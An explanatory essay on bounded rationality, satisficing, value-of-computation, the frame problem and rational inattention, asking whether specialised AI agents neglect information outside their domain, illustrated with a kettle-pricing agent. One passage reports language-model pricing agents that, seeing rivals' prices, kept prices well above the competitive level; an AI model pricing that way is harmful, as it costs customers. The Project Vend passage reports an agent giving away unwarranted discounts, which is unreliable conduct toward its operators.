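# Bounded rationality and the neglect of outside information by specialised AI agents

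## Bounded rationality, specialised agents and information from outside the domain

Bounded rationality is an account of how agents choose when they have limited information, time and ability to calculate. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, developed it from the 1940s onward. He meant it to replace "economic man", the textbook figure who knows every option and picks the best one. Simon was thinking of people and firms, but the account is also relevant to AI agents, since a company can give an agent one narrow job and let it act on whatever information comes with it.

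An AI agent might have the sole job of setting the price of one kettle in an online shop. Each morning it reads the past weeks' prices, sales and profits and picks a price for the day. It has no figures on wages, interest rates or unemployment. One month, sales drop by a fifth. The agent's records fit two explanations equally well. The kettle may cost too much, or households may be short of money and buying fewer kettles of every kind. An agent with only pricing and sales data may well settle on the first explanation and cut the price.

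The kettle example is invented, but researchers have built similar agents. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which language models repeatedly set prices. One version of the agent used summaries of its own past profits, while another read the raw market history, including rivals' prices. When copies of the first version competed with each other, prices moved toward the competitive level. Copies of the second could keep prices well above it. The information a pricing agent receives may therefore matter a good deal to its customers, who did not benefit here when the agent saw more. The two versions also differed in how often the model intervened and in the form of its answer, so the difference in results can't be attributed to rivals' prices alone.

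Even if putting resources into one domain reduces an agent's attention to facts outside it, it doesn't follow that the agent misjudges the wider situation. Simon's theory helps to show why these are separate claims, though people tend to state them as if the first implied the second.

### What Simon put in place of economic man

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) gave the name "global rationality" to the kind of rationality economists then assumed. A globally rational agent knows which outcomes *s* may follow from each possible action *a*, and the probability P<sub>a</sub>(s) of each outcome. It assigns a value V(s) to every outcome and takes the action with the largest sum of V(s) × P<sub>a</sub>(s) over all outcomes.

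The scheme leaves no room for unforeseen consequences, and it requires the agent to rank every outcome against every other. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations when they make complex choices. In chess, for example, eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10<sup>24</sup> lines of play. Simon estimated that a player who looks only for a clearly winning position needs to examine fewer than 100.

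Simon's replacement starts from a smaller set, the options that the agent actually considers. The agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of putting a value on each one. It examines options one at a time and stops at the first one with a satisfactory outcome. Simon called the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology. In a 1956 sequel, he used the word "satisfice" for the whole procedure.

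His own example is the sale of a house. The owner decides that $15,000 is acceptable. If offers of $13,500, $14,200, $15,600 and $18,000 are due on four successive days, the owner refuses the first two, accepts $15,600 and never learns of the $18,000 offer. The owner doesn't need to know any probabilities to decide this way. The acceptable price also changes with experience, falling, perhaps to $14,000, after a run of poor offers and rising after a run of good ones.

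The best possible rule requires much more information, as Simon showed in an appendix. Each day's acceptance price should equal what the owner can expect to get by waiting, assuming good choices on all later days. Suppose the house must be sold within three days, and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the owner accepts any offer, which is worth $15,000 on average. On the second day, only an offer above $15,000 beats waiting. One comes a third of the time, so reaching the second day is worth (1/3 × $18,000) + (2/3 × $15,000) = $16,000, and on the first day the owner should hold out for more than that. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know the chances of every offer on every later day, as the rule requires.

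Now suppose a credit squeeze lowers every offer by $3,000, and the owner hasn't heard about it. On the first day someone offers $15,000. An owner following the calculated rule refuses, although no better offer can now arrive and the correct threshold has dropped to $13,000. A satisficer with a few more days to sell would lower the acceptable price after some bad offers and sell at a sensible price, without learning of the squeeze. Both owners ignored the squeeze, but this hurt the one who relied on a precise model that had gone out of date.

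### From limited minds to specialists

Bounded rationality implies that a limited agent will leave something unexamined, but doesn't specify what. It therefore doesn't yet show that the agent will ignore facts from outside its domain in particular. In Simon's 1955 model, the agent considers a subset of options, whereas the claim about AI agents concerns facts. The options in a house sale arrive in a fixed order, but Simon admitted that he had no theory of which options people look at first when the order isn't fixed.

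In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) recalled a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. Their administrators seemed to agree on the programme's aims but quarrelled constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. The standard method in economics textbooks was to compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody had any way to measure that. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

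When people cannot connect an organisation's overall goal to particular actions, they judge those actions against a smaller goal where they can see the connection. Simon called this subgoal identification. People's knowledge, experience and position shape which smaller goal they pick. In 1958 Simon and a colleague analysed data on how executives read a business case, and the results were consistent with this. This part of the theory comes closest to the claim about AI agents. An agent that prices kettles may be unable to tell how its price affects the company as a whole, but it could still judge that price by yesterday's profit on kettles.

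The same lecture lists dividing work among specialists as one of the standard ways in which limited minds cope with problems too large for them. Specialisation is therefore first a remedy in the theory, and any harm it does has to be weighed against what a single unspecialised agent would have managed.

Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, and most of its cost falls on the reader, so giving the specialist more of it is not necessarily a cure. Simon's best-known remark on the subject, from a 1971 essay, is that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the surrounding passage, which compares information to two pet rabbits that multiply until the neighbourhood is short of lettuce. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* starts from the same passage and surveys how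 firms allocate attention.

Simon drew a design rule from this. A new department or computer reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An assistant that reads forty reports and hands over one page meets that condition. But someone or something has to decide what goes on the page, and that choice can leave out a fact from outside the domain.

### Neglect and misjudgement

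"Specialised" can mean several things when applied to AI. Here a specialised agent is an AI system whose training, instructions, inputs or place in a team confine it to one domain, and it matters which of these confines it. An outside variable is a fact beyond that domain that bears on whether the agent's decision is right. For the kettle agent, household income is an outside variable, but rainfall in Peru presumably isn't. Global information means the outside variables that describe the whole system in which the agent acts, such as the state of the economy or what other agents know. Neglect is leaving an outside variable out of a decision or a report. Misjudgement is a confident wrong belief, or a bad decision, that results from neglect.

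Neglecting outside information is often reasonable, most simply because the information can cost more than it is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To follow decision theory strictly, the bettor would have to compute the digit, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. A kettle seller who buys a macroeconomic forecast to choose between a price of $29 and $30 may waste money in much the same way.

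Ignoring outside information can also be defended when the information takes no effort to get, because a model that takes in many factors can fit chance patterns in the data it has seen and then predict new cases badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on small data sets, crude rules that give every factor equal weight commonly beat regressions that estimate the best weights. With thirty days of sales and twenty economic indicators, the kettle agent could probably find an indicator that seems to explain the dip, but it would probably be the wrong one.

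Whether ignoring information helps therefore depends on the environment. Simon's 1956 sequel dealt with the environment's role, and in 1990 he compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the actor. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, use this image to sort later interpretations of bounded rationality. Many economists treat it as optimisation that includes the cost of information. Rational inattention, a later economic theory in which agents choose what to learn, belongs to this group. Todd and Gigerenzer object that such an agent would have to know what further searching would find before doing it. Many psychologists treat bounded rationality as a catalogue of human errors. Todd and Gigerenzer prefer a reading in which a simple rule is good or bad only relative to an environment. For example,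 guessing that a city you have heard of is larger than one you haven't works well where larger cities tend to be better known, and badly elsewhere.

On the economists' reading, the kettle agent is right to leave out household income whenever the figure is worth less than the resources it requires. On Todd and Gigerenzer's reading, it is right to do so if sales figures reliably provide the same information. The omission alone is therefore not grounds for faulting the agent on either reading.

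As well as testing language models in their pricing experiments, Bichler and colleagues paired off seven conventional learning algorithms in a simple market where the cheapest seller takes every sale. The market settled at competitive prices within 10,000 rounds when both algorithms made full use of the rival's price, but took a median of about 600,000 rounds when neither did. Excluding pairings with one algorithm that tended to keep prices high, 20 of the remaining 21 pairings were in the competitive range after ten million rounds. In a market that stays the same, a seller's own profits eventually reflect what its rival is doing, so a seller that neglects the rival's price learns more slowly.

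Real markets don't stay the same for 600,000 rounds. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a changing market in which a language-model agent runs a software company for 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and sets prices, advertising and research spending, among other things. Customers' tastes drift, the economy goes through cycles and competitors improve, but the agent gets only partial and delayed evidence of these changes. Three of the models tested (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8) finished above the starting balance in their best runs, and none matched a fixed program of hand-written rules. These results are weak evidence that agents fail to keep track of the wider world, because the agents were running a whole company rather than doing a specialised job, and poor planning could equally explain the results.

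Neglecting outside information leads to misjudgement only when the agent is also overconfident about what its own records can show. In the month when kettle sales fell, the agent might have reported that "sales are down, and these data cannot separate our price from a general slump". It would have left out household income but believed nothing false. It might instead have cut the price a little, seen no improvement and restored it, losing a small sum to learn that price wasn't the problem. It misjudges if it treats its records as all the relevant evidence, firmly concludes that the kettle is overpriced and keeps cutting. An agent can make or avoid this error however much information it has.

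An agent can also make bad decisions without neglecting outside information. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. The agent gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, and an employee pointed out that they made up about 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but Anthropic reports that it did not reliably learn from such mistakes. Because the agent had the decisive fact in its conversation, overlooking the wider situation is the wrong explanation for the shop's losses.

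### The parts of a language-model agent

Psychology offers some support for the idea that concentrating on one thing crowds out others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a model by the psychologist Nilli Lavie in which a person's mental resources are finite and harder tasks use more of them. Someone sitting an important exam doesn't hear the coughing in the room, while someone reading idly in a café overhears the conversation at the next table. The article also describes an experiment in which people who practised ten of twenty facts about an imaginary island later recalled the other ten worse than people who had practised none. "Cognitive bandwidth" is a loose name for the amount of information an agent can handle at once. The stricter term, capacity, means the total information an agent can process for one decision, which formal models measure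 in bits.

These findings are about people, and language models work differently. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the text it can take in at one time, including its instructions, any documents, search results and what it has written so far. If the current unemployment rate is not in the window, the model can use only what it learned in training, which may be a year old.

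Inside the model, a component called an attention head mixes information from earlier tokens according to attention weights, which are numbers that sum to one. If three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising one weight means lowering at least one of the others. Within a single head, weight is therefore scarce, much like the lettuce in Simon's example. Attention weights still differ from attention in the psychologist's sense, because a model computes many sets of them, in parallel and in successive layers, and a fact that gets little weight in one set may still shape the answer.

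Developers and users can narrow such a model in several ways. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples, such as a million pricing decisions. A task instruction ("set the price that maximises profit on this kettle") is only text in the context window, and the next user can replace it. The owner can also restrict the inputs, as with the pricing agents that received summaries of past results and their own earlier notes instead of the raw market history.

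The last way is to make the agent part of a team. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes how Anthropic later put its shopkeeper under a second AI agent, a "CEO" that set business goals and approved strategies. In many systems, a lead agent divides a task among subagents. Each subagent typically works in its own context window and sends back a short report, so anything it noticed but left out never reaches the lead agent.

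## Identifying what the agent is short of

Anyone who claims that an agent's work on pricing kettles leaves it with less of some resource for considering the rest of the economy has to identify that resource. Pricing must use it up, considering outside facts must also require it, and it must be impossible to replenish. A language-model agent can run short of at least five things, and only some of them meet these conditions.

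The first possible shortage arises during training. The numbers that training adjusts, called parameters, hold what a model has learned about both kettles and recessions, so fine-tuning on a million pricing decisions can damage its knowledge outside the domain. A training run of fixed length can also include only a limited number of examples. But the two subjects stop competing when training ends, because a model doesn't use up its knowledge of recessions by working on kettles. The developer can also pay to avoid the problem, for example with a larger model, a longer run that mixes in general text, or a second model that keeps its original parameters.

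The context window has a fixed size, but it runs out of room for outside facts only when it is full. Suppose a window holds 200,000 tokens. A month of kettle sales might take 2,000 of them and a summary of the latest economic statistics another 1,000, so the sales records would not crowd out the statistics (though a long text may still dilute the attention weights on each fact). Longer jobs can fill the window. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) mentions a benchmark whose tasks can run to more than 150 tool calls and 200,000 tokens, and cites evaluations in which models' effective context was well below the advertised limit. The owner can divide the material among several agents, each with its own window, but something then has to combine their reports.

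Inference computation is the work a model does while answering, and operators usually limit it by capping the tokens the model may generate as it reasons. Under a cap, tokens used on kettle margins are not available for interest rates. The cap is mostly a question of money, though, and the operator can raise it or have a second copy of the model look at interest rates at the same time. Money helps less with a deadline, because extra copies don't speed up a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before.

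A limit on output length restricts what the agent reports, which may be much less than it considered. If the kettle agent has fifty words for its daily note, a sentence on household income displaces one on margins, even when the agent weighed both. The scarce resource here is the reader's attention, since extra words take little compute to generate. Simon's rule about departments that produce more information than they absorb concerns the same scarcity.

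An agent's access to information usually depends on what it has been connected to, not on a budget it uses up. The kettle agent lacks unemployment figures because nobody connected it to them, and it would still lack them if it did no pricing work. Its owner's design explains both the narrow job and the missing figures, so the job didn't cause the gap. The exception is an agent whose searches draw on the same allowance as the rest of its work.

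Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts the limits an operating system imposes on a program regardless of its purpose with budgets that an agent may negotiate according to the value of its goal. An agent that can ask for more tokens, or start another copy of itself, can do more work inside its domain without giving up anything outside it. To find out which shortage matters, a judge can relax one limit at a time. If the kettle agent still blames the kettle's price after the owner doubles its reasoning tokens, but mentions a slump once the income figures are in its context window, it was short of information rather than computation.

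### What models do with a fixed budget

Models neglect parts of a task when they are given a fixed budget. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one allowance of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models could see how many points each question carried, and could skip questions or take them in any order. A question counted as attempted if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate stretches of reasoning. Five open-weight models attempted 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest.

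Which questions the models left out depended mostly on the order of the exam. In the 20-question exams, later questions received less effort, with a correlation of −0.48 between position and effort. The correlation between points and effort was only 0.11. Two DeepSeek-V4 models, the strongest in the study, largely kept to the order given, so they scored 16 to 19 points lower when the exam opened with hard questions worth few points than when it opened with easy, valuable ones. In one set of ten-question exams, about a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even when it could use up to 40,960 tokens on each one alone.

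Scarcity here led the models to neglect late questions rather than those from a foreign domain. If the kettle agent's instructions and sales records come first and the economic news last, neglect by position will look exactly like neglect by domain, and the judge needs to reorder the material to tell them apart. None of the seven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the strongest current models may ration their effort better.

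With 20 questions, all seven models scored higher, by 5 points on average, when each question had its own run and an equal share of the tokens than when the questions shared one budget. Separate runs also stop questions from interfering with one another, so the budget may not explain the whole gain. With five questions, scores were 2.6 points higher with the shared budget. Telling the open-weight models to plan their spending raised the share of questions they attempted in the long exams from 40% to 54%, but the models spread the tokens more evenly without favouring the questions worth more.

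### The value of one more computation

A model that rationed its effort well would need to compare the benefit of further thinking with the resources it uses. Simon's satisficer avoids the comparison by stopping at the first acceptable option. Russell and Subramanian write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this account describes real decision makers but gives no general method for designing them. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a standard in 1971. He called ordinary expected-utility maximisation "type I" rationality and defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Simon described the same goal in 1976.

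From the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the standard into a rule for choosing computations one by one. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of the computing. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value.

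This example takes some figures from *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), multiplies them by 100 and treats them as dollars. An agent has three options. Option A is equally likely to lose $150 or gain $150, option B is equally likely to gain $25 or $175, and option C is certain to gain nothing. The agent can pay $20 to work out exactly what A will bring, and another $20 to do the same for B.

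If the agent acts at once, it picks B, which is worth $100 on average. If it investigates A first, half the time it discovers the $150 and switches, and otherwise it stays with B, for an average of $125. This computation improves the decision by $25 and costs $20, so its net value is $5. Investigating B before acting would waste the $20, because even if B turns out to bring only $25, that still beats the average for A, and the agent would still choose B.

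Now suppose C brings $100 for certain. If the agent investigates B and finds only $25, it can take C instead, so the average rises to $137.50. Investigating B is now worth $17.50 after its cost, compared with $5 for investigating A, although nothing about A or B has changed. Hay and colleagues conclude that no method of scoring each option separately can always identify the right one to investigate. For the kettle agent, this means that the importance of household income depends on what the agent can do. The figure may be worthless while the agent can only change a price slightly, but decisive once it can also cancel next month's order.

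These sums cover only one step ahead, and Hay and colleagues warn that an agent using a one-step rule tends to stop too early. In the case where C brings nothing, investigating B is worth minus $20 under the one-step rule. But if the agent plans to go on to investigate A when the news about B is bad, investigating B is worth $1.25. Outside facts may often be useful in the same way, as a first step. A national unemployment figure might not change the price of a kettle by itself, but it could prompt the agent to check whether toasters are selling badly too, and the result might decide the price.

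The rule also depends on the agent's own beliefs. An agent that is certain its price caused the drop will see no value in checking household income, however little effort that takes, so it can follow the rule perfectly and still misjudge the situation.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian point out a flaw in Type II rationality. Choosing the best computation also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem. They therefore applied the standard to whole programs instead of to each episode of thinking. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program *l* that maximises V(*l*, M, E) among all the programs its machine M can run. E is the set of environments the agent may face, with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of running the program in them. For example, a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold a vast but finite number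 of programs. So at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules, including losses on the clock, though nobody knows which.

They illustrate the idea with a machine that has to read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose, using figures from their paper, that it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always comes after 8 seconds, the machine should run the slowest procedure. If the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment within 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure has a 50% chance and an expected value of 0.25, so the machine should run that one instead, even though the machine itself has not changed.

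A kettle agent that never looks at the economy may be running the best program for its machine, provided slumps are rare and do little harm. If slumps become common, the same program becomes a bad one. People who call an agent's neglect a fault therefore need to say which environments it was supposed to handle and how often each comes up, but they seldom do.

### Deciding what is irrelevant

Bounded optimality moves the hard computation from the agent to its designer. An agent that has to decide for itself what to ignore faces a regress. To have a good reason for ignoring household income, it must work out that the figure isn't worth considering. This takes effort, so it should first work out whether that effort is worthwhile, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage suspected that a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would end in paradox,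 but he could not prove it.

In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz sets out a related puzzle. Suppose an agent can go left, go right, or calculate which is better and then do that. If left is better, calculating leads to the same act as going left straight away, but takes more time and effort. Decision theory then seems to recommend never calculating, which doesn't help an agent that doesn't yet know left is better.

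In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described artificial intelligence's version of this problem, the frame problem. In its technical form, the problem is to represent in logic what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't change. Cutting the price of a kettle doesn't change its colour, the owner's name or the height of the shop door, and a program that reasons in formal logic needs a compact way to represent this. Logicians have more or less solved the technical problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Philosophers took up the wider question of how anyone makes decisions based on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't.

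Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a robot whose spare battery is in a room, on the same wagon as a time bomb. The first robot knows the bomb is on the wagon, but pulls the wagon out to save the battery without realising that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, sits outside the room identifying thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore until it too is blown up.

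The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the problem is more fundamental than slow programs, because any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other. Whether the kettle is overpriced may depend on toaster sales, a rumour about a factory closing, or a change in the tax on tea. How well the evidence supports a belief also depends on all the others taken together, for example on which overall account is simplest. Relevance is in this sense a global property, whereas a computation, as Fodor understood it, works on the symbols immediately available to it. A program must then either search all its stored beliefs or risk missing something relevant.

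An agent cannot search everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Christopher Cherniak's calculation for someone with only 140 independent beliefs. Those beliefs can be true or false in about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup> combinations, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all for consistency.

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version of the frame problem its loosest and grandest reinterpretation. Fodor summed up his version as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson accept that a mind can't know in advance what will prove relevant, and ask how it could still have non-arbitrary expectations of relevance. This seems the better question for judging AI agents, since an agent needs only a decent guess about where to look next. Chow (2013) likewise treats the frame problem as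 a family of related problems, and progress on some is possible without solving them all.

### Ways to stop the regress

People and machines do stop thinking and act, so something must end the regress in practice. One way to end it is to deliberate in advance. *Learning to select computations* treats the choice of what to compute as a decision process that a program can learn to handle. The exact value of a computation generally can't be calculated, but *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes several workable approximations. A learned rule takes little computation to apply, but it comes from past environments. If household income never mattered in training, the agent will have learned to ignore it.

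Another answer is a stopping rule that an agent can revise. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, propose that a coding agent estimate how much it needs to read, attempt the task on that basis and read more only if a check fails. On 121 simulated edits, this method and the strongest alternative both succeeded every time, but this method cost 85% less. Yin and Feng also tested it with GPT-4o on a real software library, using the project's own tests as the check. It used the fewest resources and was the fastest of the methods they compared, with a similar success rate. However, starting with little reading is safe only where a missed fact makes some check fail. Software tests fail promptly when an edit is wrong, but the kettle agent gets no such signal, since a price cut made for the wrong reason still goes through and sales may recover on their own.

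Language models offer an answer to the frame problem that Dennett and Fodor didn't consider. If you ask one why kettle sales might fall, it will probably mention household budgets, although no programmer wrote a rule connecting the two, because it learned such connections from text. This makes the frame problem much less of a practical obstacle, since an agent can now get a plausible list of relevant facts by asking one question. It doesn't answer Fodor in principle, because a plausible list can still omit the one odd fact that matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests models empirically by giving them the frame problem as a prompt in ordinary language.

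An agent may be able to judge relevance and still fail to act on that judgement. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found that reasoning models carry information about when to stop thinking, but the usual ways of generating text from them obscure it. The models in Fan and colleagues' exams had the point values but hardly used them. Upreti and colleagues describe the same gap in the 16 models they evaluated, which may have had signals about their own reliability but failed to choose their actions accordingly.

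Making the choice explicit appears to help. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) introduces an agent that deliberately decides what work is worth doing next. At the main budget settings, it beat the matched alternative in every comparison across four benchmarks and three frontier models, and it often kept improving with larger budgets where the alternative levelled off. The paper concludes that on long runs this decision "becomes work in its own right", so for a working agent the regress is more a source of extra work than a paradox.

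### Simon in the papers of 2026

Several 2026 papers apply bounded rationality to AI agents, but not all test it. Foster bases a definition of agency on Simon's account and observes that an agent must continually decide how much computation, money and human attention to spend on deciding. The paper is conceptual and has no experiment.

Yin and Feng measure how much effort an agent uses beyond the minimum a task requires, relative to that minimum, so an agent with a score of 4 has used five times the effort it needed. They are concerned with over-reading, the opposite of neglect. In their opening example, an agent asked to swap one icon on a web page re-reads the icon library, the site's folders and the dependencies before changing two lines. GPT-4o also over-read, though less than the simulated agents did. An agent with a narrow task and a generous budget may well look at too much.

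*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents drew together on a shared canvas under a word limit, which the paper calls bounded rationality. An agent that could describe the emerging collective shape within the limit was free to act on its description. The experimenters told any agent that couldn't to copy a neighbour's choices. The drawings soon became simpler and more alike. Copying alone would make the drawings converge, so this result doesn't show that a tighter limit made the agents attend more to the whole, which would contradict the prediction about specialists.

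The closest test of scarcity is the exam study by Fan and colleagues, which builds on Russell and Wefald rather than Simon. It varies how many questions share a budget, but all the questions in an exam come from the same domain. A test of the claim about specialised agents would hold the budget fixed, increase the work inside one domain, and measure whether the agent still notices a fact outside that domain.

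## Calculating what a limited agent will ignore

The theory of rational inattention predicts how much of an outside fact an agent will still take in if the work inside its domain becomes more important while its capacity stays fixed. The economist Christopher Sims proposed the idea in 1998. Economists needed several separate assumptions to explain why prices and spending respond so slowly to news, and Sims thought limited attention might replace them all. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treated a decision maker's observations as messages that pass through a communication channel of finite capacity. Anyone can look up interest rates for free, but a decision maker can use only a limited amount of the available news in each decision, and chooses which news to take in.

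Simon's house seller never optimises anything, whereas a rationally inattentive agent divides its attention in the best possible way. This seems a lot to ask of an agent with limited abilities, but Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) reply in their survey, *Rational Inattention*, that the agent can work out a good division once and reuse it, or arrive at one through experience. They expect the theory to fit repeated decisions with plenty of available information, and to fit sudden one-off decisions badly. A driver knows where to look for road signs, but probably won't look in the best places when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. The theory should therefore be better at describing how an agent sets a kettle price every morning than whether it notices the first slump in ten years.

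### Information in bits

The theory measures information by the uncertainty it removes. Suppose weekly demand for the kettle follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². Its entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is ½ log<sub>2</sub>(2πeσ²) bits. Information that lowers the variance from σ² to *v* removes ½ log<sub>2</sub>(σ²/*v*) bits. After the agent learns *b* bits, the remaining variance is σ² × 2<sup>−2b</sup>. Each bit cuts the variance to a quarter, which halves the typical error. If the agent's guesses are typically off by 4 kettles, one bit can reduce the error to 2 kettles, and two bits can reduce it to 1.

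Capacity in the theory counts only the information that affects the decision, so a capacity of 2 or 3 bits can describe even a language model that reads thousands of figures before it sets a price. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2009), in *Optimal Sticky Prices Under Rational Inattention*, get the same results whether capacity limits what a firm observes or how closely its prices follow conditions. An outsider can therefore estimate the bits from behaviour. If an agent's forecasts and the real figures are jointly normal and independent from one period to the next, a correlation of ρ between them corresponds to ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − ρ²)) bits. A correlation of 0.71 is about half a bit, and one of 0.97 is about 2 bits.

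### Dividing the bits

Now give the agent several independent variables to follow. Each has a variance and a weight *w*, its stakes, which is the cost of a squared error of one unit. The agent chooses the number of bits *b* for each variable to minimise the sum, over all the variables, of

w × variance × 2<sup>−2b</sup>

while the bits add up to no more than its capacity K.

The benefit of giving a variable a little more capacity is proportional to what remains of its term in this sum (the exact rate is 2 ln 2, about 1.39, times the remainder). The agent should therefore start with the variable that has the highest product of stakes and variance, and give it all the capacity until its remaining term falls to the level of the second-highest. It then divides further bits to keep the two terms equal until they reach the level of the next variable, and continues in this way until the capacity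 runs out. A variable whose term starts below the final level gets no capacity. This procedure is called reverse water-filling.

With one local and one global variable, let R be the local variable's stakes times its variance, divided by the same product for the global variable. The global variable gets K/2 − ¼ log<sub>2</sub>R bits, or none if that number is negative, and the local variable gets the rest. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt derive the same rule for firms.

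Suppose local demand has a variance of 16, household income has a variance of 1, and errors about either are equally harmful. Then R is 16 and ¼ log<sub>2</sub>16 is 1, so the kettle agent gives household income K/2 − 1 bits.

| Stakes of local demand | Capacity (bits) | Bits on local demand | Bits on household income | Variance left in local demand | Variance left in household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
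| Equal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 times as high | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 16 times as high | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

When the local stakes rise sixteenfold at 3 bits, the agent stops following household income, as the claim about specialised agents predicts. Errors about household income cause as much loss as before, but local errors now cause more. The agent is right to stop, because keeping half a bit on household income would raise its total loss from 5 to 8.5. At these stakes, it will follow household income again only if its capacity increases. In general, household income gets no bits until capacity exceeds ½ log<sub>2</sub>R bits, a threshold that rises by one bit with every fourfold rise in R.

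Specialisation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the owner leaves the stakes alone but fine-tunes the agent on kettle sales, so that its uncertainty about local demand starts each day at a variance of only 1. R falls to 1, and an agent with only 2 bits now uses one on each variable. It has less left to learn about kettles, so it has capacity left for outside information. Putting resources into one domain is therefore predicted to reduce attention to the outside if it raises the stakes inside the domain, but to increase it if it lowers the uncertainty there.

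The rule assumes that losses grow with the square of the error and that all variables are normally distributed. Sims (2005) warns in *Rational Inattention* that economists often assumed normally distributed uncertainty where they couldn't justify it as optimal. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt found that this assumption was a good approximation at the capacity they studied but a poor one at much lower capacity. The rule is therefore least reliable for agents with very low capacity, which ignore the most information.

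Yes-or-no decisions need a different calculation, because information is useful only if it could change the answer. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant, who may turn out to be worth a little more or a little less than the alternative. In one illustration, the employer ignores the application if it is already about 90% sure of the answer before reading it.

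### A fixed budget or a price for each bit

In these examples, more attention to local demand means less to household income, and vice versa, only because capacity is fixed. Sims's 2003 model had a fixed limit, but most recent work lets the agent use as many bits as it likes and subtracts a constant penalty from its payoff for each one. The agent then allocates bits to each variable until the benefit of one more falls to the size of that penalty, whatever happens to the other variables.

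With equal stakes and 3 bits, both remaining terms are 0.5, so further capacity is worth 1.39 × 0.5, or about 0.69 per bit. An agent that could buy bits at 0.69 each would choose the same division, with 2.5 bits for local demand and 0.5 for household income. If the local stakes then rose sixteenfold, it would buy two more bits for local demand and still use half a bit for household income.

More work on kettles therefore reduces attention to the economy only if the agent cannot get extra capacity, or if capacity becomes more expensive as the agent uses more of it. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a financial model in which investors have a fixed capacity for attention. When one market becomes more volatile, investors shift attention to it from an unrelated, healthy market, which raises uncertainty about the healthy market and lowers its prices. If investors could buy more capacity at a constant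 price, volatility in one market would not affect the other.

For an AI agent, a hard deadline is close to a fixed capacity, and a per-token charge with no cap is close to a constant price.

### Learning about one variable from another

Household income and kettle demand usually move together to some extent, so an agent that studies one learns something about the other. Suppose their correlation is 0.8. Then 64% (0.8²) of the variance in household income moves with kettle demand, and the other 36% is separate. If the agent uses 2 bits to study kettle demand, it cuts the variance of kettle demand to a sixteenth. This also removes fifteen sixteenths of the shared 64%, so the variance of household income falls from 1 to 0.4, although the agent never studied income. Learning as much by studying income directly would have taken about two thirds of a bit.

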